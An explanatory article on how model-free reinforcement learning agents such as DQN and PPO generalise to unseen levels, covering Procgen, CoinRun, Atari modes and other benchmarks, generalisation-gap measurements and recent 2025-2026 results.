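# How model-free reinforcement learning agents generalise to new levels and tasks

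## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The environment may be a video game, a simulated robot or a physical machine. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes in what the agent observes, often a raw image, and outputs an action or a score for each action.

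An agent generalises when it does well in situations it never met in training, which many agents fail to do. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that master ten levels of a video game and then fail badly on the eleventh, though people move between such levels easily. Older research used "generalise" more narrowly, to mean behaving well in unvisited states of the same environment. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it in the sense relevant here, where the agent trains on one collection of environments and is tested on a different one.

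### A platform game

The example here is a simple platform game similar to CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues built for their experiments. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles and monsters that kill the character on contact. A generator builds each level from a whole number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and new seeds give a practically endless supply of new ones. Each attempt at a level, called an episode, ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

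The state is everything that affects what happens next: the character's position and speed, the position of every monster, and the whole layout, including the parts off screen. The agent receives only an observation, here a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. A single still image does not show how fast anything is moving, so Cobbe and colleagues painted the character's speed into a corner of the picture. At each step the agent picks an action, such as moving right or jumping, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. In this example, the coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth nothing.

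The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues set it to 0.999 for CoinRun because an ideal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin 50 steps away is then worth about 9.5 points, and a coin 500 steps away about 6.1. With γ at 0.99, the distant coin would be worth 0.07 points, and the agent would have almost nothing to learn from at the start of a long level.

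A policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into a probability for each action. Here it is a neural network. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from a given state if the agent follows that policy from then on. In the platform game, the value is close to 10 one step before the coin, and 0 once the character is falling onto a saw it can't avoid. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process. The process is partially observable when the agent sees only part of the state, as in the platform game.

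### Learning without a model

A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function from experience, without learning to predict the environment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-free methods into those that learn values and derive a policy from them, and those that adjust the policy directly.

Q-learning belongs to the value family. The agent learns an action-value function Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. If the estimates were perfect, the best policy would simply be to take the action with the highest Q. To improve them, the agent takes an action, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves its old estimate towards a target:

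$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Suppose the network gives "jump" a score of 4 in some state, the jump brings no reward, and the best action in the next state has a score of 6. The target is 0.999 × 6, or just under 6, so the update raises the score for "jump" towards the target. Using an estimate to build the target is called bootstrapping. It spreads information about the coin's reward backwards through the level one step at a time, but it spreads errors the same way.

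The deep Q-network (DQN) does this with a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven Atari 2600 games using only the screen, the score, the end-of-game signal and the list of legal actions. The agent stores its recent experience in a memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too alike to make good training data. It sometimes acts at random to find out what untried actions do. DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

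Policy-gradient methods leave out the detour through Q and change the action probabilities directly. The standard one in research on generalisation is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It works in rounds. The current policy plays for a fixed number of steps, usually in many copies of the game at once. A value network, which often shares most of its layers with the policy, estimates the return from each state along the way. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each action taken, in essence how much better things went than the value network had predicted:

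$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} V(s_T) - V(s_t)$$

Here V(s_T) estimates the rewards that would have followed after the recording stopped at step T, so PPO bootstraps too. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely.

The difficulty is that a large change based on one batch of play can wreck a policy. PPO therefore looks at the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

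$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, if an action with a probability of 0.40 turned out well, raising its probability past 0.48 brings no further benefit in training until the agent collects new data. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result, Schulman and colleagues got 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on how far the policy could change.

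A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions, using either a model it has learned or known rules, and uses these predictions to plan or to train a policy. In the platform game, it could predict before jumping that it would land on a saw. A model-free agent has only the values or probabilities that its network has learned from past rewards.

### Levels as contexts, and the gap between them

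To distinguish one level from another, Kirk and colleagues use the contextual Markov decision process, which splits the full state into a pair (s, c). The part s changes from step to step, as the character and monsters move. The context c stays fixed throughout an episode; formally, every transition to a different context has probability zero. A new context can change the starting state, the dynamics, the reward rule or how the state is drawn on the screen, but not the set of available actions. *Before We Adapt* (2026), on agents that learn a world model, describes this framing as the usual one in work on generalisation.

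The context may be visible to the agent or hidden from it. In the platform game, the context is the seed, which is hidden. Showing the seed on the screen would hardly help the agent on a new level, because the number has no usable relation to the layout. If the context were the strength of gravity, showing it would help, since a policy could learn to jump harder when gravity is stronger.

An experiment on generalisation needs a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The agent trains only on the training contexts, and in a zero-shot test it then plays the test contexts with no further training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that in transfer learning and meta-learning, by contrast, the agent gets several episodes in the new setting to adjust. A zero-shot agent may still adapt within an episode if its network has a memory, for example by lengthening its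 second jump after the first one falls short.

Write J(π, C) for the average return of policy π over levels drawn from the set C. The generalisation gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

An agent trained on 200 seeds might take the coin in 960 of 1,000 episodes on those levels, for an average undiscounted return of 9.6 points. If it takes the coin in 680 of 1,000 episodes on seeds it has never played, its average return there is 6.8, and its gap is 9.6 − 6.8 = 2.8 points. The gap should be reported with the test return, because an agent that acts at random on both sets has a gap of about zero.

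### What can be new

At test time, an agent can face a new level from the training range, a level from outside that range, or a new goal. The word "generalisation" covers all three, but results on one carry over poorly to the others.

The least demanding test uses new levels from the same generator as the training levels. The experimenter generates the training levels from some seeds and the test levels from others, as in Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun. Such a test is called in-distribution because the obstacles, the physics and the mix of easy and hard levels are the same as in training. An agent that has learned to play the game, rather than just particular levels of it, should score nearly as well on the test levels as on the training levels.

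An experimenter who can set only a level's seed cannot control how a test level differs from the training levels. That requires a game with adjustable parameters. Kirk and colleagues use the example of friction and gravity, which both suit a platform game. Suppose that in training either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1.

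- A test level with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 calls for interpolation. The exact setting may be new, but it lies within the range of training.
- With friction and gravity both at 0.5, each value is familiar and the combination is not.
- With friction at 0.2, or gravity at 1.5, the agent has to extrapolate beyond anything it has met.

The last two are out-of-distribution tests. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard method to extrapolate correctly to entirely unseen values without some further assumption or prior knowledge. Recent results fit that view. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO agents controlling simulated bodies performed steadily in their training environment, but their return stayed low when the experimenters changed the mass, friction or gravity.

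The goal can also change while the environment stays the same. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* uses "task generalisation" for cases where only the reward function changes, and "dynamics generalisation" for cases where only the way the environment works changes. Suppose the platform game now rewards the agent for reaching a gem on the upper path, and the coin stays where it was. At the fork, the agent receives the same image as before, but the right action is now the opposite one. No policy that takes only the image as input can be right for both goals, so the agent also needs some signal of which goal applies.

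Images make generalisation harder because they are full of irrelevant detail, such as a background that differs from level to level, and a network can learn to base its actions on that detail as easily as on the obstacles. Long episodes also make it harder because a level takes dozens or hundreds of decisions, and a single bad one on an unfamiliar stretch can lose the agent the coin.

### Why Atari scores did not show the problem

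For years the field's main test bed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of several dozen Atari games. Researchers trained an agent on a game and reported its score on that same game. The training and test sets contained the same single context, so the generalisation gap was zero by construction.

The variety of games in the collection made this easy to overlook. DQN's learning algorithm was general in the sense that it used the same network design and training procedure for every game. But each game got its own trained network, and, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained on one game could not play another well.

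*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) also points out that each game began in the same state and that the same actions always led to the same outcome, so an agent could in principle score well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. The paper demonstrates this with the Brute, an algorithm that does little more than replay the best sequence it has found so far. On the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN averaged 3,501. Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions", a 25% chance at every step that the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

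So DQN was reacting to the screen rather than replaying a memorised sequence of actions. This is limited evidence of generalisation, because sticky actions disturb the agent's play without taking it anywhere new. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Procgen, raised this objection and tested it directly. The researchers trained PPO agents on a fixed sequence of levels, ending each episode at the first failure, which is roughly how an Atari game works. In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training curves alone would have suggested progress. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

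Atari games have no generator of new levels, so researchers can't run quite the same test on them. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, instead altered the games' memory to create variations, most of them easier than the original. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and agents had learned to infer the ball's height from the paddle. One variation keeps the opponent still while the ball flies towards the agent, which removes this cue but leaves the ball visible. Across 15 games with one variation each, people who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the variations. The most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others did worse. All of these agents had trained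 with sticky actions.

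## Which benchmarks test generalisation, and what does each hold out?

A generalisation benchmark consists of an environment and a rule for dividing its levels into a training set and a test set. Kirk and colleagues count 55 environments with enough variety to be divided this way. Each can be divided in more than one way, so two papers can use the same game and measure different kinds of generalisation.

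### Procgen

OpenAI released Procgen in 2019, and it is still the standard test of generalisation to new levels. Its 16 games include CoinRun, a maze, a side-scrolling shooter called StarPilot, and BigFish, in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. Researchers normally train a separate network on each game and test it on new levels of that game, not on other games.

In every game, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. Cobbe and colleagues designed the games to need little memory. They removed the speed display from the corner of CoinRun's image, which made that game considerably harder.

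The seed determines everything the generator chooses, including the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. In the maze game, it also determines the size, which ranges from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels can be solved, so impossible levels explain very few failures.

The protocol has two versions. The full version uses the hard setting, with 500 training levels and 200 million steps per game, which took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The smaller version uses the easy setting, with 200 levels and 25 million steps, and took about three hours. "Easy" and "hard" describe the whole mix of levels, and individual levels vary widely in difficulty within each setting. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because agents in their experiments began to generalise at around that number.

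After training, the agent is tested on levels drawn from the full distribution. This includes the training levels, but there are so many levels that the agent will almost never meet one it trained on. Some researchers exclude the training levels from the test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on seeds from 200 upwards.

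Raw returns can't be averaged across the games, because a perfect score is 10 in CoinRun and about 64 in StarPilot. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale each game's return R with two constants:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Procgen normalises returns using a minimum and maximum for each game. On the easy setting, these are 5 and 10 for CoinRun, and 2.5 and 64 for StarPilot, so a return of 6.8 becomes 0.36 in CoinRun but only 0.07 in StarPilot. The suite's overall score is the mean normalised return over its 16 games.

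The upper constant is the best possible return where that is easy to work out. For StarPilot and FruitBot, it is the score that PPO reached after 8 billion steps. The lower constant is the score of a policy trained with its view blanked out. This policy still averages 5 in CoinRun, presumably because running and jumping to the right is often enough. Random play usually scores below zero on this scale. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) measured a return of 3.28 for random play in CoinRun, or −0.34 after rescaling.

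Some Procgen scores don't measure generalisation because no levels are held out. Cobbe and colleagues also use the suite to measure how quickly agents learn, training and testing on the full distribution of levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) runs all 16 games on a fixed set of 200 levels, half easy and half hard, and reports returns on those same levels.

### A competition with hidden games

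Once a benchmark is public, researchers can tune their methods to its games. To guard against this, the organisers of a competition at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference, built four new games that the entrants never saw: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. Entrants submitted training code rather than trained networks, and the organisers ran that code on each game for 8 million steps. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

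Ten teams reached the final, which used the 16 public games and the four hidden ones. In the generalisation track, each team's code trained on 200 levels of each game, and the organisers tested the resulting agent on 1,000 randomly chosen levels. The code trained afresh on each hidden game before the test, so the hidden games tested whether a learning method carried over to a new game. Each agent only had to generalise to new levels of a game it had trained on.

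The winning team, TRI, scored a mean normalised return of 0.61, against 0.20 for the organisers' PPO baseline. In a parallel track with no limit on the number of training levels, TRI scored 0.77 and the baseline 0.37. Each figure is the best of three trials, so these results slightly overstate typical performance.

The teams placed quite differently in the two tracks. The entrant who came second with unlimited levels came eighth with only 200. MSRL rose from seventh to second, using ordinary PPO with careful tuning and a penalty on large network weights. Learning quickly and generalising from few levels were evidently different skills, at least on this budget.

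### Fixed levels and Atari modes

Before generated levels became common, researchers held out parts of existing games. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) used 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games. The games are divided into zones, each with its own textures and objects, and most zones contain several levels, called acts, with different layouts. The researchers held out one act from each of 11 zones with multiple acts, so the test levels have new layouts but mostly familiar textures and objects.

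An episode lasts up to 4,500 steps, or about five minutes of play. The agent earns reward for moving right, although some levels require it to go back left for a long stretch first. In one level, such a stretch takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds.

The Sonic test lets the agent practise on each test level for a million steps, so it is not zero-shot. The score is the average over all the episodes in that period. PPO trained from scratch scored 1,489. PPO that had first trained on the other levels scored 3,128, so the earlier training helped. People who had practised on the training levels for two hours scored 7,438. Cobbe and colleagues later wrote that agents struggled to generalise from the small number of Sonic levels and that progress was hard to measure, which is why they generated levels in CoinRun.

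Atari games offer a different kind of variation, because many of the originals had console switches that changed the mode and difficulty. Machado and colleagues added these settings to the Arcade Learning Environment. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) proposed training an agent on a game's default setting and testing it on the others. An advantage of these modes is that game designers made them decades ago to entertain people, so researchers could not have tailored them to suit an algorithm.

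Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default settings of four games and tested it on other settings. In one mode of Space Invaders, the shields above the player's ship slide from side to side. An agent trained on the default game scored 259 in this mode, while one trained from scratch in it scored 754. In a mode of Freeway with buses and more, faster traffic, the default-trained agent scored 0.2 and the one trained from scratch scored 4.8. Training from scratch is only a rough baseline, since the agent trained that way on another Freeway setting scored zero.

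Atari modes can't supply a large training set. The 48 games with more than one setting have 414 settings in total, or fewer than nine each on average. The modes also differ from the default in whatever ways the designers chose, often in several ways at once.

### The same task with a new appearance

Visual tests change the image the agent sees but keep the task and physics the same. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) builds on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies for an agent to control, such as a pole to balance on a cart. The original suite always shows the body from the same camera against the same background. The new version adds random colours, random camera positions and background videos, each with an adjustable strength from 0 to 1.

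In one experiment, agents were trained on the plain picture and then tested on each distraction separately. Because the strength of a distraction is adjustable, the results for each kind form a curve of score against strength rather than a single score. The best methods lost half of their score at a strength of 0.6 for colour but at only 0.2 for the camera. For backgrounds, they lost half when the new video made up less than a tenth of the blended image.

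In the suite's combined benchmark, which applies all three distractions at once, the agents appear to have trained under the distractions as well, so a low score can mean that they failed to learn the task rather than to generalise. The best performer on the easy version was QT-Opt, a form of Q-learning for continuous movements, trained on randomly cropped images. It averaged 820 without distractions and 317, or 39% of that, with mild distractions that stayed fixed during an episode. Multiplying the separate effects of the three distractions would predict 48%.

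Researchers have since built similar tests on other simulators. *VIGOR* (2026) tests an agent that learns a world model. It uses seven kinds of visual change at two strengths on the DeepMind Control Suite, and three levels of difficulty on the robotics simulator Robosuite. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on visual changes along known axes.

### Levels written to order

MiniHack lets researchers write their own levels. Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (*MiniHack the Planet*, 2021) built it from parts of NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game with more than 580 types of monster and 450 items. The agent can receive the dungeon as symbols, text or pixels.

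The designer describes a level in a short script and can leave parts of it for the generator to fill in. For example, a script can specify two rivers of water, ice or lava, and two random monsters in random places. A researcher could use only water rivers in training and only lava rivers in the test, while varying the layout in the same way in both. Any difference in performance beyond the usual gap on new layouts would then come from the lava.

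To test generalisation, Samvelyan and colleagues recommend training on a limited number of seeds and testing on held-out seeds or the full distribution. However, they trained and tested their own baseline agents on the full distribution, so those results don't measure a generalisation gap. For example, all the baselines solved a small room with a key but none solved a larger version, which shows that they failed to learn the larger version.

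Other benchmarks vary the goal as well as the level. Meta-World is a set of up to 50 simulated robot tasks, and XLand is a set of 3D worlds in which the agent receives a description of its goal. CARL is a collection of varied environments whose settings researchers can control.

| Benchmark | Observation | Length of an episode | What differs at test time | In- or out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
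| Procgen | 64×64 colour image | One level | New levels of the same game | In |
| NeurIPS 2020 competition | 64×64 colour image | One level | New levels; four games hidden from entrants | In, for the trained agent |
| Sonic | 320×224 colour image | Up to 4,500 steps | 11 new layouts, with practice allowed | Close to in |
| Atari modes | Game screen | One game | Mode or difficulty | Out |
| Distracting Control Suite | Camera image | Fixed by the control task | Colours, camera, background | Out if training uses the plain picture |
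| *KAGE-Bench* | Image | One run | Known visual factors | Out |
| MiniHack | Symbols, text or pixels | Set by the designer | Seeds, or features the designer chooses | Either |
| NetHack | Symbols and text | One full game, with over 50 dungeon levels | New dungeons | In |
| CARL | Depends on the environment | Depends on the environment | Named settings, such as physical parameters | Either |
| XLand | 3D view and description of the goal | One game | Worlds and goals | Either |
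| Meta-World | Positions of robot and objects | One robot task | Goals or whole tasks | Either |

### What a seed hides

The platform-game agent described earlier reaches the coin in 96% of episodes on its training levels and 68% on new ones. The new levels differ in backgrounds, gaps and monsters all at once, so the scores do not show which of these differences caused the drop.

Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that rely solely on seeds because the experimenter can control only the number of training seeds. To measure the effect of one factor, a researcher would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart. It is also hard to confirm that a test level combines familiar elements in a new way, since nobody has a record of the combinations in training. A method that solves one problem, such as unfamiliar backgrounds, may barely raise the overall score.

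Kirk and colleagues want to keep generated levels because hand-made ones can't provide enough variety. They propose using a generator to produce the layouts while the experimenter sets the factors under study. Their examples include MiniHack and Obstacle Tower, a 3D game with generated floors and adjustable visual features.

*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) is a version of Procgen that exposes more than 200 of the generator's settings across the 16 games, from the game mechanics to the attributes of the agent. Researchers can use it to vary one feature of a game while keeping the others the same.

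However, research practice has changed less than the tools. The Procgen studies of August and September 2026 described above still select levels by seed. In May 2026, *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* repeated the complaint about Procgen and three similar benchmarks, and instead used CARL, which was already on Kirk and colleagues' list. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* also changes known physical quantities, but in standard control tasks without generated levels.

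Language models may make custom games easier to make. *PlayTrain* (September 2026) uses them to write JavaScript games, including copies of Atari and Procgen games and variants of them. One variant of Breakout has smaller bricks, three balls in play, and no replacement for a lost ball. A drop in an agent's score on this variant would still be hard to explain unless the researcher asked for each change separately. The published training curves show agents learning the originals and the variants, but don't measure transfer between them.

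Researchers still use seed-based tests in late 2026 because they take few resources to run and allow comparison with years of earlier results. Keshari examined twelve Procgen codebases from 2019 to 2025 and found that eleven evaluate agents on held-out levels. The design has also spread to other games. In *Stack more levels* (November 2026), Arimura, Li and Togelius trained PPO agents on generated Super Mario levels and tested them on 1,000 held-out ones. Visual tests are also current. *VIGOR*, for example, dates from October.

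### Scoring by certificate instead of by success

All of these benchmarks score an agent by its results. In June 2026, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal proposed checking instead whether the agent makes steady progress at each step. They argue in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that counting successes takes many test runs and does not show where an agent went wrong.

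Their method applies to a numbered series of similar tasks. In one example, a car must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and in each successive task the start and the goal lie one unit further to the left. A certificate is a function C(s, i) that gives a number to each state s in task i. It must meet four conditions:

- it is zero or more at every safe state along a demonstration;
- it falls by more than a fixed amount ε at every step until the goal;
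- its value at the goal of one task is higher than at the start of the next;
- it is negative at every unsafe state, such as a collision.

The first two conditions ensure that a demonstration reaches its goal. If C starts at 10 and falls by more than 0.5 at each step, the car must arrive within 20 steps, because otherwise C would drop below zero, which the conditions don't allow. The last condition rules out a collision on the way, because C can't be both negative and at least zero.

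Subramanian and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate C, using successful and failed demonstrations from the first four or five tasks. They then ran each agent on later tasks in the series and measured the share of states at which it broke a condition. The experiments used a simulated car and two robot arms. In all of them, agents with a smaller share solved more unseen tasks.

The method requires a deterministic environment, collisions that end the attempt, a regular series of tasks with the same dynamics, and a planner that can produce good demonstrations. In the experiments, each state consisted of two to eight numbers, not an image. Procgen's levels do not form such a series, and its agents see only pixels.

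The method is also circular, because it tests generalisation with a certificate network that must itself generalise to tasks outside its training set. The proof covers only the demonstrations, not the behaviour of a new agent on a new task. An agent might also reach the goal by a safe but unusual route that breaks the conditions. The score's correlation with success is good evidence that it works on these tasks, but a researcher with a different series of tasks would first need to count successes to check that it works there.

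## How large is the gap on unseen levels, and what does it measure?

In CoinRun, an agent trained on 100 levels gets the coin in more than 99% of attempts at those levels and 67% of attempts at new ones. Training on more levels shrinks this gap, though in some games closing it takes tens of thousands of levels. An agent that has learned nothing also has a small gap, so a small gap does not prove that an agent can play.

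### CoinRun's curve

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine PPO agents on CoinRun for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth was given a new level in every episode. Episodes averaged about 100 steps, according to their summary of the work, so the ninth agent saw roughly 2 million levels once each. The agent with 100 levels must have played each one about 20,000 times.

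The researchers repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets and measured each agent's success over 10,000 episodes. They tested two networks, a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one taken from the IMPALA agent. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent took the coin.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
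|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The gap falls from 33 points at 100 training levels to 2 points at 4,000 with the deeper network, but is still 12 points at 4,000 with the small one. So the number of training levels an agent needs depends on the network as well as the game. The small network also does worse on its training levels as their number grows, presumably because it can no longer learn each one separately.

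The 67% at the top of the table overstates the agent's ability, because even poor play often succeeds in CoinRun. In Procgen's slightly different version, even the policy that gets no visual input takes the coin about half the time.

Agents need many more training levels to close the gap in a harder game. Cobbe and colleagues also built RandomMazes, in which the agent searches a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells and sees only the 9 by 9 patch around it. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. An agent trained on 16,000 solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at about 128,000.

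### Why more levels can raise the training score

Cobbe and colleagues ran the same kind of test on all 16 Procgen games, training PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game the agents overfitted strongly to the small sets, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Procgen's full protocol uses only 500 training levels, so a sizeable gap is the normal result on the benchmark.

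In many of the games, the score on the training levels also rose once the training set passed a certain size. In supervised learning, by contrast, a network usually fits a larger training set less well. The clearest numbers come from CoinRun-Platforms, an earlier variant of CoinRun with several coins scattered over a larger level, where agents trained for 2 billion steps.

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
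|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

As the number of training levels grows, the training score first falls and then rises. The agent can probably learn 100 levels more or less by heart, which is almost no help on other levels, but 1,600 are hard to memorise, so its training score drops. With hundreds of thousands, it probably has to learn skills that work on any level, and those skills also help it on its training levels.

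Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels vary in difficulty, so a large set contains a gradual range from easy to hard. An agent that learns to clear a single monster on an easy level can use that skill to get further into a hard one, where it finds coins it would never have reached by chance. This helps because a reinforcement learning agent has to find the reward before it can learn from it, whereas a supervised network receives the right answer for every example from the start.

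This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiments did not vary the curriculum separately from the number of levels. Training on CoinRun-Platforms had also not converged at 2 billion steps, and with unlimited levels it took around 6 billion to converge, at a score of 20. Some of the rise in the table may therefore be due to faster learning rather than a higher final score.

### Levels in a fixed order

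The fixed-sequence experiment described earlier, in which Cobbe and colleagues imitated Atari, belongs at the far left of these curves. They used the easy setting, and the agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game. The agents therefore trained on only about 20 levels, and practised the early ones far more than the late ones.

Almost none of the agents' skill carried over to levels in random order, which is unsurprising with so few levels. Memorisation and real learning both produce a rising training curve, so distinguishing them requires a test on other levels.

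### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies use the Procgen protocol that needs less compute, with 200 easy training levels and 25 million steps. In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) report training and test scores for all 16 games. Their agent, HYPER++, places the network's last features in a curved space that suits tree-like data, and adds several measures to stabilise training. They tested it with PPO and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO that trains the policy and the value function in separate phases.

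The scores below are interquartile means of the normalised returns. This average drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so one exceptional game cannot dominate it.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| HYPER++ with PPO | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| PPG | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| HYPER++ with PPG | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

In August 2026, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reported a score of 0.39 on new levels for a form of Q-learning, against 0.27 for PPO. The two studies' PPO baselines are close, which is some evidence that their scores are comparable. The winning score of 0.61 in the 2020 competition is not comparable with these because it is an ordinary mean, includes the four hidden games, and is the best of three trials.

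The averages don't reflect how much the gap varies between games. In CoinRun, HYPER++ with PPG scored 9.8 out of 10 on its training levels and 9.0 on new ones. In StarPilot, it scored 45.3 and 43.7. But its score fell from 8.6 to 5.2 in Jumper, from 9.1 to 6.0 in Maze, and from 5.4 to 3.6 in Heist, where the agent must open locks to reach a gem. The Q-learning study also lists Heist and Maze, along with Chaser, among the games that remain difficult, and attributes this to sparse rewards and the long run of actions needed to reach them.

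Scores on the hard setting are more difficult to compare because training protocols differ. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, trained on 1,000 hard levels for 100 million steps, while the original protocol uses 500 levels and 200 million steps. Their change to the network made little difference to scores on easy training levels but a larger difference on new levels. Their largest network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest standard one.

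### Small gaps that mean nothing

The gap, shown in the last column of the table above, is a poor guide to which agent is better. PPG has a slightly larger gap than PPO, 0.20 against 0.19, but plays much better on new levels. When Klein and colleagues removed the normalisation step from HYPER++, the agent failed to learn. It scored 0.01 on training levels and 0.00 on new ones, the smallest gap in the study. Cobbe and colleagues had noticed the same problem in Procgen's first results, where a few games had small gaps only because the agents played badly on both training and new levels.

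In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari proposes comparing both the training and test returns with a random floor, which is the return of a policy that picks uniformly at random among the 15 actions, measured on the same levels with the same evaluation code. Measuring it takes minutes. Procgen's normalised scores do not provide this floor, because zero on that scale is the score of a policy that cannot see the game, although Trumpp and colleagues describe it as random play.

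Keshari trained PPO on eight of the 16 games for 8 million steps, with 200 easy levels for training and 100 others for testing. Two networks with three random seeds each gave six agents per game, or 48 checkpoints in all. Each result averages three draws of 128 episodes per agent, and the random policy played the same draws.

The study also compares two ways of using a trained policy. In sampled evaluation, the agent picks its action at random according to the policy's probabilities, as it did in training. In greedy evaluation, it always takes the most probable action. The agent behaves nearly the same under both rules if one action has a probability of 0.98, but very differently if the two most probable actions have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28.

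| Game | Random play, new levels | Sampled, new levels | Greedy, new levels | Gap, sampled | Gap, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
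| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

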